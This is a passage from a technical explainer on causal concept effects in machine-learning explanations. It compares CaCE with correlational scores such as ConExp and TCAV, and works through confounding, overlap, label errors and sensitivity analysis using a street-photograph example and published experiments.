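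Chen and colleagues tested the loan case with a logistic regression that predicts default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to the average one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and setting the feature to its mean lowers the predicted log odds by exactly that amount.

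For the gene case, Chen and colleagues took expression data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values identified more of the 40, because those values also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But they got similar results from interventional values by switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

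The gene experiment shows that using correlations can help to find causes, but an explanation that is true to the data can still be wrong about the world. In the simulation, only the 40 genes and random noise affected the response. In real patients, the stage of the disease could affect both gene expression and the response to a drug, and the conditional ranking would then place genes higher merely for reflecting the stage. *FADO* (2026) treats effects in the data-generating process as a separate target. It trains a transformer on simulated datasets with known intervention effects to predict such effects from a new dataset.

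CaCE is true to the model in that its outcome is the classifier's output, f(X), and it sets a concept instead of selecting inputs that already have it. The objection about impossible inputs applies less to CaCE, because the process g generates a complete photograph or review from the new concept values. But changing one concept without changing the others can still produce unusual combinations, such as a review that praises every dish and complains about everything else.

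### From the model back to the world

Under strong conditions, a model's behaviour can reveal effects in the world. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output when one feature is set to each of its values in turn and the other features keep their values in the data. They point out that its formula matches Pearl's formula for computing a causal effect by adjusting for other variables. The plot therefore shows the feature's effect on Y if the model's output f(x) equals the expected value of Y given the features, adjusting for the other features removes all confounding, and the feature of interest influences none of them.

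Zhao and Hastie apply this to housing data from 506 areas around Boston. The predicted house price hardly changes with air pollution until pollution is fairly high, and then the price drops. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding, and recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses for more careful study.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which an effect on a model's prediction identifies a direct cause of the true outcome. These include a model that reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, no unobserved variables, and no features that are consequences of the outcome. The teacher's model fails the last condition because grades are a consequence of studying. CEBaB satisfies it because the raters read the text before choosing a rating. But BERT is far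 from meeting the first condition, with a score of 0.70 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the five ratings.

Cheng and colleagues describe measures of this kind, including CaCE, as associational. That is a fair warning about the true outcome, but CaCE is still a causal effect on the model's output. The mistake is to carry it over to the world without further assumptions. Several such inferences are invalid:

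- **The model responds to a concept, so the concept affects the outcome.** The teacher's model responds to grades, which do not affect past study time.
- **The model ignores a concept, so the concept has no effect.** A lasso can drop a gene that affects the drug response because it has kept a correlated one.
- **The model predicts well, so its effects are right.** The pneumonia model could predict deaths accurately under the existing policy and still mislead a hospital about who needs intensive care.
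- **Changing the concept will change the outcome as it changes the prediction.** Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, warn that explanations of a model can lead people to make changes that have no causal effect. A loan applicant might follow such advice and get a better score from the bank's model while remaining just as likely to default.

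## Why correlational concept scores can mislead

Comparing inputs that have a concept with inputs that lack it can give a wrong answer, even when the question is only about how a model behaves and not about the world.

### Cars that get the credit for bicycles

Take 1,000 street photographs, half of which show a bicycle. A car appears in 90% of the photographs with a bicycle and in 10% of the rest. Suppose the classifier gives these mean bicycle scores:

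| Contents | Photographs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 450 | 0.05 |
| Car only | 50 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle only | 50 | 0.85 |
| Both | 450 | 0.90 |

A car raises the score by 0.05 whether or not a bicycle is present. If the four groups differ in nothing else that affects the score, CaCE is 0.05.

The simplest correlational score skips the step of holding bicycles fixed. Goyal and colleagues use it as a baseline and call it ConExp:

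ConExp(C, f) = E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0]

Of the 500 photographs with a car, 450 also show a bicycle, so their mean score is (450 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.10) / 500 = 0.82. For the 500 without a car, it is (50 × 0.85 + 450 × 0.05) / 500 = 0.13. ConExp is the difference between these means, 0.69, which is almost fourteen times the car's effect on the score.

The other 0.64 comes from the bicycles. A bicycle raises the score by 0.80, and bicycles are 80 percentage points more common in the photographs with cars, which gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. This part doesn't depend on how cars affect the score, so ConExp would be 0.64 even if cars had no effect on it. If a car lowered the score by 0.05, ConExp would be 0.59, which has the wrong sign.

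ConExp correctly measures how much higher a score to expect when a photograph is known to contain a car, but this is different from the car's causal effect on the score. An engineer preparing the classifier for a car-free town centre would wrongly conclude from ConExp that the scores will fall sharply.

### How TCAV works

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a more elaborate score, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It looks inside the network. As before, φ(x) is the list of numbers, or activations, that one layer computes from the input x, and t computes the output from those activations. For the concept "car" and the class "bicycle", the procedure is:

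1. Collect photographs of cars and a set of random photographs. In some of their tests, Kim and colleagues used only 30 photographs per concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations φ(x).
3. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the cars, is the concept activation vector.
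4. For each photograph of a bicycle, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇t(φ(x)) · v. It measures how fast the bicycle logit rises as the activations move a tiny distance along v.
5. Report the share of those photographs for which S(x) is positive.

A score of 1 means moving along v raises the bicycle logit in every bicycle photograph, and a score of 0 means it never does. Random directions should score about 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

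Other concepts can affect v at step 3. If the car photographs contain more bicycles than the random ones, bicycles help the probe tell the two sets apart, and v will point partly towards bicycles. Kim and colleagues show a harmless case. They learned a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three best matches were pinstripes, perhaps because of the executives' suits and ties.

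Even a slight tilt in the probe's direction can produce the maximum score. Suppose a layer has two units, a₁ for cars and a₂ for bicycles, and the bicycle logit is 5a₂, so cars have no effect on it. If a₁ is noisy, the probe can detect cars more accurately by also using a₂, and its direction might be v = (0.98, 0.20). The directional derivative is then 5 × 0.20 = 1 for every photograph, and the TCAV score for cars is 1.0. A direction that points mostly toward bicycles, such as (0.20, 0.98), has a derivative of 4.9 and the same score of 1.0.

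The significance test does not detect this error because it removes directions that vary at random between runs, and a tilt towards bicycles has the same sign in every run.

### The experiments of 2019

Goyal and colleagues ran four experiments in which they compared ConExp and TCAV with the true effect and tested their own estimates from a generative model. They could measure the true effect directly in three of the experiments, which used the coloured bars, the coloured digits and the objects pasted onto scenes.

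In the digit experiment, each digit from 0 to 9 had a mean colour, and each image's colour was drawn from a normal distribution around that mean, with spread σ. The smaller σ was, the more strongly colour correlated with the digit. Seven such datasets were used for training, with σ from 0.02 to 0.05.

The fourth experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The classifier predicted whether a face was a man's or a woman's, and the concept was blond hair. Here Goyal and colleagues approximated the true effects using StarGAN, an image generator that can recolour hair realistically, and used these approximations as reference values.

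In the table, "99/1" means that 99% of the training examples in one class and 1% in the other had the concept. The pairs of classes are horizontal and vertical bars, bathrooms and showers, and women and men.

| Concept | Training data | True effect | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| | 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| | 99/1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
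| Pasted object | 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| | 99/50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| | 95/5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| | 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair (StarGAN reference) | 60/40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| | 99/50 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| | 95/5 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| | 98/2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| | 99/1 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Digit colour | σ = 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| | σ = 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.154 | 0.160 |

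ConExp is too high in every row, and the bars show why most clearly. If a perfect classifier ignored colour and was tested on images with the same mix as its training data, its ConExp would be the share of red bars that are horizontal minus the share of green bars that are horizontal. That is 0.20 for the 60/40 data, 0.96 for 98/2 and 0.98 for 99/1, all within 0.02 of the paper's measured values. So for these three classifiers ConExp mostly reflects the test images, and it would have been almost the same whether or not the classifier used colour.

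A concept with a high ConExp can have a large effect on the classifier or none. The 99/1 bars show a case where a correlated concept does have an effect. The size of the effect also depends on the classifier's design. On the coloured digits, Goyal and colleagues found larger colour effects in a deep network, ResNet-100, than in simpler ones trained on the same images.

ConExp ranks the classifiers in the same order as their true effects for the bars, the pasted objects and all seven digit datasets. Among the face classifiers, it misorders only the two trained on the 95/5 and 98/2 data, whose reference values are close together and approximate. But these rankings compare the same concept across classifiers, and a stronger correlation in training raises both the effect and ConExp. Explaining a classifier usually requires comparing different concepts within it, as with the cars and bicycles,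 and the table contains no such comparison.

### Was TCAV wrong?

Goyal and colleagues describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations and say that it overestimates the importance of concepts. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because TCAV's column is not on the same scale as the true effect. TCAV reports the share of images in which the concept raises the logit, not the size of the increase. A concept that raises the logit by a tiny amount in every image should get a TCAV score of 1.0. Kim and colleagues note that the score uses only the sign, and that one could use a measure of magnitude instead.

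The value that indicates no influence also differs between the two scores. It is 0 for CaCE and about 0.5 for TCAV. Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV gave colour a score of zero when the colours were balanced across the classes. Under TCAV's original definition, zero would mean that the colour direction lowered the class score in every image. They may have rescaled the score or set insignificant results to zero, but they don't say. They also don't explain how they put TCAV on the scale of the digit experiment, where its values are close to those of ConExp.

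Repainting the bars did not change the predictions of the bar classifier trained on 90/10 data, yet its TCAV score for colour was 1.0. The 98/2 classifier had a lower score, 0.96, even though colour had an effect of 0.47 there. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably distorted TCAV's results.

This may be right, but the two results could also both be correct, because TCAV uses the logit and the effect is a change in probability. If red raises the logit for "horizontal" from 6 to 8, the probability only rises from 0.998 to 1.000. The effect would round to zero even though colour influences the classifier. Measuring the true effect in logits as well would have shown whether the two results conflict.

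TCAV is also only partly correlational. Its directional derivative measures the effect of a small intervention, in which the activations move along v and nothing else changes. Correlations enter through the choice of v. A score of 1.0 can therefore be correct about the direction v but misleading about colour if v does not represent colour alone. Even with a perfect v, the score would describe the effect of a tiny change inside the model, whereas CaCE describes the effect of the full change from one concept value to another in the input.

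Kim and colleagues had reported a controlled experiment with a better result for TCAV. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. They then tested each network on images without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely.

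The choice of examples probably helped. Kim and colleagues found the caption direction using images in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption, so no recognisable cucumber could influence the probe. Even if captions always matched objects in the training data, the examples that defined the concept did not have that correlation. Goyal and colleagues do not describe the images they used to learn their concept directions. If these had the same bias as the training data, the direction for "red" would have mixed colour with orientation.

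### Finding a cleaner direction

Later work treats the mixing of concepts as a problem that one can measure and reduce. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give a formal definition. The direction v for cars is entangled with bicycles if every photograph with a bicycle lies further along v than every photograph without one:

φ(x⁺) · v > φ(x⁻) · v for all x⁺ with a bicycle and all x⁻ without

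The TCAV score for cars then includes the effect of bicycles. A direction that falls well short of this strict definition can still give a misleading score, as the slightly tilted one above does. Nicolson and colleagues found that entanglement made the TCAV results for a skin-cancer classifier uninterpretable, and that the choice of images without the concept substantially changed a direction's meaning. They recommend comparing the directions of related concepts before trusting any of the scores.

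One remedy, recommended in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), is to take all the probe's examples from a single class. For the street scene, the probe would separate bicycle photographs with cars from those without. Every example then contains a bicycle, so the probe cannot use bicycles to tell the two groups apart. The same restriction corrects ConExp, which is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 among the photographs with bicycles. Anything else that accompanies cars, such as the crowds on busy streets, can still bias the direction.

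Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust the directions instead. On CelebA, directions learned separately for concepts that often occur together, such as "beard" and "moustache", turned out to be similar. Their method learns all the directions together and adds a penalty for any pair that is not at right angles:

L = L_CAV + α ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the directions fit their concepts, the rows of V are the directions, and I is the identity matrix. With a moderate α, the directions became almost perpendicular and still separated images with each concept from images without it about as well as before. With a very large α, they no longer separated the images as well.

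When Erogullari and colleagues used the directions to edit faces, moving a face along the original "necktie" direction added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses. The adjusted direction added the necktie with much less effect on other features. However, perpendicular directions are not necessarily correct. A network may represent two concepts along overlapping directions, and the penalty would then move both away from the directions the network uses. The penalty also doesn't account for concepts that nobody has labelled.

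Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, give more direct evidence that concept scores depend on the images used to compute them. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the dark outline of a microscope lens, then added the outline to some test images. Across nine test sets, they raised the outline's correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the classifier never changed, the outline's importance according to a linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. The TCAV-based scores stayed high and drifted up and down.

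Rane and colleagues treat any importance assigned to the outline as an error, because the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. This is too strict by CaCE's standard, since an unfamiliar black ring can still change a classifier's output, for example by covering part of the lesion. But such an effect would not explain why the probe's score rises with the correlation.

Their own method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together with the true class. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. In the same nine tests, the outline's share was less than 1% in the last two layers.

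They also tested the methods on simulated images, where they could intervene on each concept to find its true share of the variation. The simulation included irrelevant concepts that were correlated with relevant ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's importance scores for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of 1.2 at most.

ICON's advantage was in the inner layers. For the model's output, which is what CaCE measures, an ordinary regression on all the concepts did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benefit there seems to come from considering the concepts together. Rane and colleagues also acknowledge that ICON is still observational. It assigns shared variation to the strongest concept by convention, because the data can't establish which concept is responsible,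 and a concept's share of variation doesn't indicate whether it raises or lowers the output.

### Ranking concepts in the wrong order

Some users don't need the size of an effect and only want to know which concepts matter most. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, define a property for this purpose. Let S be a method that gives a score to each concept change. It is order-faithful if, for changes c₁ → c₁′ and c₂ → c₂′ in concepts C₁ and C₂:

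E[S(c₁ → c₁′)] > E[S(c₂ → c₂′)] exactly when CaCE(c₁ → c₁′) > CaCE(c₂ → c₂′)

Because the expectations are over datasets, an order-faithful method can still get the order wrong in a particular sample. The ranking also uses signed effects, so a change of −0.50 ranks below one of +0.01.

ConExp fails this test in the street scene. Suppose a traffic cone raises the bicycle score by 0.10 and is equally common in all four groups of photographs. ConExp is then 0.10 for cones and 0.69 for cars, even though the cone's effect is twice the car's.

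Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, meaning that they rank changes correctly, for every data-generating process. They define a "non-causal" method as any function of the inputs, the model's outputs and the values of the concept in question. For any such method and any data-generating process, they prove that there is a slightly modified process, with a new model, in which the method ranks two changes wrongly.

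The second part assumes a hidden confounder that is present exactly when the concept is. Suppose parking signs appear in every photograph with a car and in no others, and nobody has labelled the signs. One classifier adds 0.20 to its score for a car and nothing for a sign, while another adds 0.20 for a sign and nothing for a car. Both give every photograph the same score, so a non-causal method must give the same explanation for both. But a car has an effect of 0.20 on the first classifier and none on the second. If a cone adds 0.10 in both, no such method can rank cars and cones correctly for both classifiers.

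The proof does this in general. It starts with a change c₁ → c₁′ whose effect exceeds that of a rival change by d, and adds a hidden variable C₀ that equals 0 exactly when C₁ = c₁. The new model is

f′(x) = f(x) + 2d · 1[C₁ = c₁] − 2d · 1[C₀ = 0]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the observed data the two extra terms always cancel, so f′ and f give the same outputs. An intervention that changes C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ removes the first term but not the second, which lowers the effect by 2d and reverses the order. Gat and colleagues print the two terms with opposite signs, which would widen the gap, but swapping the signs repairs the proof. They also let f′ read the hidden variable directly, as a simplification.

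The theorem covers less than its wording suggests. ConExp is a non-causal method by this definition, but TCAV isn't, because it uses the network's activations and gradients as well as its outputs. The definition also excludes methods that use the labels of other concepts. Someone with both car and bicycle labels can calculate the effect of 0.05 from the observed photographs alone, as in the first table, though even that calculation would fail if there were unlabelled parking signs. The theorem also shows only that a bad case exists, not how common such cases are.

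The guarantee for approximate counterfactuals depends on a strong assumption. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as an input for which the model's output equals its output for the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. The average difference in outputs is then an unbiased estimate of CaCE, which implies the correct order of effects. Whether an image editor or a language model produces inputs that meet this condition has to be tested empirically.

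Suppose that in a tenth of the photographs, an editor mistakenly adds or removes a bicycle along with a car. Each mistake adds 0.80 to the measured difference for that photograph, so the estimated effect of a car becomes 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.13. Cars now rank above cones again, and averaging over more edits from the same editor would not change that.

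## When a concept effect can be identified from data

An analyst who cannot edit photographs but has a large labelled collection of them can sometimes still work out how much the presence of cars affects the classifier's bicycle score. The calculation is simple, but whether it gives the right answer depends on assumptions about how the photographs came about, and the analyst can check only some of these against the photographs.

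### The adjustment formula

Let X(c) be the photograph as it would have been with concept C set to c, so that E[f(X) | do(C = c)] is the average of f(X(c)). Let Z stand for the other labelled concepts, which here means only whether there is a bicycle. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the standard derivation, which runs as follows for a classifier:

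1. E[f(X(c))] = Σ_z E[f(X(c)) | Z = z] · P(Z = z). An overall average is the weighted mean of the group averages. This needs no causal assumption.
2. = Σ_z E[f(X(c)) | C = c, Z = z] · P(Z = z). This step needs ignorability: within each group, the photographs that happen to have C = c must be no different, in whatever else moves the score, from those that don't. It also needs overlap, because a group with no C = c photographs has no such average.
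3. = Σ_z E[f(X) | C = c, Z = z] · P(Z = z). This step needs consistency: a photograph that already has C = c must be the one that setting C to c would have produced.

The last line is the adjustment formula, and it contains only quantities that the analyst can observe. In the collection of 1,000 street photographs, half show a bicycle, so each group gets a weight of 0.5:

- with a car: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50
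- without a car: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45

The difference is 0.05, the car's true effect, whereas ConExp was 0.69.

To estimate a total effect, the adjustment set Z should contain confounders but not mediators or colliders, so Gat and colleagues require a causal graph before any estimation. In the street scene, bicycle labels can stand in for the kind of street, but only if nothing else about a busy street affects the classifier's score.

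### Concepts that can change in more than one way

Consistency fails if a concept comes in unrecorded versions with different effects. Suppose a car in the foreground raises the bicycle score by 0.15 and a distant one has no effect. If a third of the cars are in the foreground, regardless of what else is in the picture, the formula gives 0.05. If two thirds are, it gives 0.10. Each result is right for the mix of cars in its own collection but may be wrong for another.

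Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem. Hernán and Taubman held that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality, since people can lose weight by exercise or by liposuction, with different results. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that on this view no state, such as high blood pressure, could count as a cause. A reply, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, points out that the effect may also depend on whether the weight comes off the waist or the hips. It argues that the consistency assumption helps resolve such ambiguities, provided researchers know in detail how the kinds of obesity are distributed among the people they study.

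Many concepts are vaguer than "car". A suit, an office background or better lighting can make a portrait more "professional". Feder, Keith and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English, where "colors" must become "colours" but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament".

The concept "male" raises a deeper objection, because causal models assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex does not fit this assumption, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Their argument is about discrimination, but it also applies to the ideal intervention for the "doctor" classifier, which puts women in the men's clothes and positions. If clothes and posture are part of what makes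 a figure look male, this swap changes only the other parts. "The effect of male" is then too broad a name for the swap's effect, though that effect is well defined and may be well worth measuring.

Some concepts cannot be set independently of others. Goyal and colleagues note that their definition can fail for mutually exclusive concepts, such as "day" and "night", which should therefore be treated as two values of one concept. Similarly, an image cannot contain a car but no vehicle. In the adjustment formula, an impossible combination of concepts is a group with no examples.

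### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Ignorability requires labels for every concept that tends to occur with C and affects the output, unless the labels in Z already account for why the two occur together. Suppose unlabelled pedestrians also raise the bicycle score by 0.10. If pedestrians are 30 percentage points more common in photographs with cars, both when bicycles are present and when they are absent, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.08. Pedestrians inflate this estimate for the same reason that bicycles inflate ConExp.

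Goyal and colleagues doubted that anyone could label all the confounders of a natural image, so they used generated images. Labeling all the confounders of a text is no easier. For example, a restaurant review can include a complaint about prices, which none of CEBaB's four aspects covers.

However, the analyst can leave out a variable that is related to the treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. In Hernán and Robins's example, immune-system genes help determine who receives a donor heart, but the analyst can ignore them if they don't otherwise affect survival. Similarly, parking meters appear with cars, but the analyst can ignore them if the classifier doesn't respond to them.

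Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, tested how the completeness of the labels affects estimates. They simulated the number of "helpful" votes on Amazon reviews from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. They then estimated one category's effect while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. The estimates came closer to the true effect as they adjusted for more categories.

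### An attempt to correct for missing labels

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, propose a method for data with unlabelled concepts, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer. They assume that the explained model's output is a linear function of all the concepts, labelled or not. This is true of the four mean scores in the street example:

score = 0.05 + 0.05 · car + 0.80 · bicycle

Without bicycle labels, a regression gives 0.13 + 0.69 · car, which reproduces ConExp. To make up for the missing labels, Gao and Chen take a language model's internal representation of each text, H, and subtract everything that the labelled concepts can predict:

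pseudo-concepts = (I − P)H

P is the matrix that projects H onto the labelled concepts. A linear model is then fitted to predict the output from both the labelled concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

MCCE was tested on CEBaB by hiding each of the four aspects in turn, then each of the six pairs. The table shows the ICaCE error, the average distance between the estimated change in the model's output and the actual change when a person edited the review. S-Learner is a regression on the labelled aspects alone. The Causal Proxy Model is a second language model trained on human-edited reviews, which MCCE does not need.

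| Explained model | Hidden aspects | S-Learner | Causal Proxy Model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | 2 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | 2 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE clearly beats the regression and roughly matches the Causal Proxy Model. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from hidden concepts, but the algebra suggests otherwise. Hidden concepts cause bias through the part of them that the labelled concepts predict, and this is the part that MCCE subtracts. In the street example, suppose H records bicycles perfectly. The pseudo-concept is then R = bicycle − 0.1 − 0.8 · car, and the fitted model is

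score = 0.13 + 0.69 · car + 0.80 · R

The car's coefficient is still 0.69. In any least-squares regression, adding a variable that is uncorrelated with the others leaves their coefficients unchanged.

The improvement probably comes from predicting the original score more accurately rather than from reducing confounding. Both methods predict the output after the change and subtract the model's actual output before it, so an error in predicting the original score goes into the estimated effect. Pseudo-concepts reduce that error. In the street example, they cut the average error over the photographs with cars from 0.66 to 0.64, even though the estimated effect of a car is as confounded as before. Gao and Chen report only the total error, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

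### Groups with too few photographs

Overlap can fail completely or nearly completely. Suppose 99% of the 500 bicycle photographs contain a car, which leaves five without one. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean score of those five has a standard error of 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. This is larger than the 0.05 effect the analyst is looking for.

If, likewise, only 1% of the photographs without a bicycle contain a car, the overall estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 40,000 photographs. With the original 90% and 10%, the standard error is 0.02 with 1,000 photographs.

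If a group has no car-free photographs, the formula is undefined. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the car's effect in that group follows the pattern of the other groups. The analyst could also drop the group, but would then be measuring the effect over a different set of photographs.

Labelling more concepts makes ignorability more plausible, because hidden confounders become less likely, but it makes overlap harder to satisfy. Just 20 yes-or-no concepts divide the photographs into more than a million groups, most of them probably empty. Hernán and Robins point out that overlap matters only for the variables that ignorability requires. If parking meters are not among those variables, an analyst who adds them as a precaution may lose the comparison between streets with and without cars without reducing confounding.

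### Why not adjust for the whole input?

The input contains every concept that can affect the classifier, including the unlabelled ones, but adjusting for all of it does not solve the problem of hidden confounders because the input also contains the concept being studied. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, discuss the effect of a rude email on how quickly people reply. The text determines whether the email is rude, so the probability of rudeness given the text is always 0 or 1, and no polite email with the same text exists for comparison.

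The problem is even worse for a classifier. Two people may answer the same email at different speeds, but a classifier's score depends only on the pixels, so the car label can't change the score once the pixels are fixed. A regression on both the pixels and the car label could fit the scores perfectly with a coefficient of zero for the car, whatever its true effect.

Adjusting for a detailed summary of the input, such as a language model's representation, can cause a milder form of the same problem. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated data in which a single hidden variable influenced the treatment and overlap held by design. They then replaced that variable with many redundant features. As the number of features grew, more of the estimated treatment probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Methods that weight cases by the inverse of this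 probability count a case with a probability of 0.01 a hundred times. Gui and Veitch address the problem by learning a summary that drops whatever predicts only the treatment.

### Errors in concept labels

The adjustment formula also requires correct labels, but people make mistakes in labelling, and large collections often use labels predicted by another model. Gui and Veitch assume that readers always recognise the attribute the writer intended. Lin and colleagues also treat their labels as accurate, but warn that errors in estimated labels can add bias.

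The street photographs show how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of the labels for one concept are wrong, at random:

| Wrong labels | Estimated effect of a car |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 10% of car labels | 0.02 |
| 1% of bicycle labels | 0.12 |
| 10% of bicycle labels | 0.44 |

Errors in the car labels put some photographs in the wrong comparison group, which shrinks the estimate. Errors in the bicycle labels distort it far more, because the adjustment no longer holds the presence of bicycles fixed. Among the photographs labelled "bicycle", 99% of those with a car show a bicycle, but only half of those without a car do.

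A labelling model's errors are unlikely to be random. A car detector trained on similar photographs may itself rely on bicycles or crowds, and would then wrongly label some busy streets without cars as containing them. High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. The analyst needs error rates within each group, for example from a hand-checked sample, and can then use them to correct the group means.

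### What an analyst can check

Overlap is the easiest assumption to test, since the analyst can count the photographs in each group. To check whether versions of a concept have different effects, the analyst can label near and distant cars separately and compare their effects, but must judge which versions are worth distinguishing.

Hernán and Robins explain that no test can confirm ignorability from the collected data, because ignorability concerns potential outcomes that nobody observed. Zhang and Cai offer a test that can only refute it. They predict the treatment and the outcome from a chosen part of the text, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are statistically dependent. Dependence indicates that the chosen part leaves out a confounder, but the test cannot rule out confounders that never appear in the text.

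Another check is a negative control, a concept whose effect must be zero. Cars parked behind the camera, like visible cars, are more common on busy streets, but they cannot appear in the photograph. If these cars were recorded, an analyst can estimate their effect with the same formula, adjusting for bicycles and visible cars. If the estimate is 0.03, the labels are missing something about busy streets, and the estimate for visible cars is probably also too high. An estimate of zero is reassuring only if the concepts missing from the labels tend to occur with both kinds of car.

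Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues use a general inequality for this purpose:

|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the treatment and the adjusted variables, and ν grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the omitted variables would add to the explanation of the outcome and the treatment weights, respectively. For the street photographs, σ is 0.2 and ν is 3.3, so the true effect could be zero if C_Y · C_D reached 0.05/0.67, or 0.075. Lin and colleagues call this ratio the robustness value.

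To judge whether 0.075 is large, the analyst can calculate the same product for a concept known to matter. Leaving out the bicycles gives about 1.02, so a hidden concept with less than a tenth of that strength could explain the car's entire effect. If cars appear in 99% of the bicycle photographs and 1% of the others, the threshold drops to 0.025.

Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison with Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs. The estimated advantage of one drug stayed positive even when they allowed for omissions as strong as masking the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". The ordinary 95% confidence interval still included zero, because robustness to omissions doesn't reduce sampling noise.

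An analyst who assumes nothing about hidden confounders can still calculate bounds on the effect, using a method the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990. Half the photographs contain a car and score 0.82 on average. The other half could score anything from 0 to 1 if a car were added, so the average score with a car in every photograph lies between 0.41 and 0.91. The photographs without a car score 0.13 on average, so by the same reasoning the average with no cars lies between 0.065 and 0.565. The effect of a car is therefore between −0.155 and 0.845. For a score between 0 and 1, these bounds are always exactly 1 apart and always include zero, so on their own they are not enough to determine the direction of an effect.

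Estimates that look much more precise may owe their precision to the method. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, made images of handwritten digits in which a hidden variable influenced both the digit and the background colour. The outcome was the colour, not a classifier's score. When they set the digit to 0, the true probability of a blue background was 0.40, and the bounds ran from 0.28 to 0.82. An existing neural causal model gave 0.58 and varied by only about 0.01 over five training runs. Chen, Ruan and Zhang changed one training setting in their own model and got answers from 0.49 to 0.72, which were all above the true value but fitted the observed images about equally well.

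## Effects on single inputs and on subgroups

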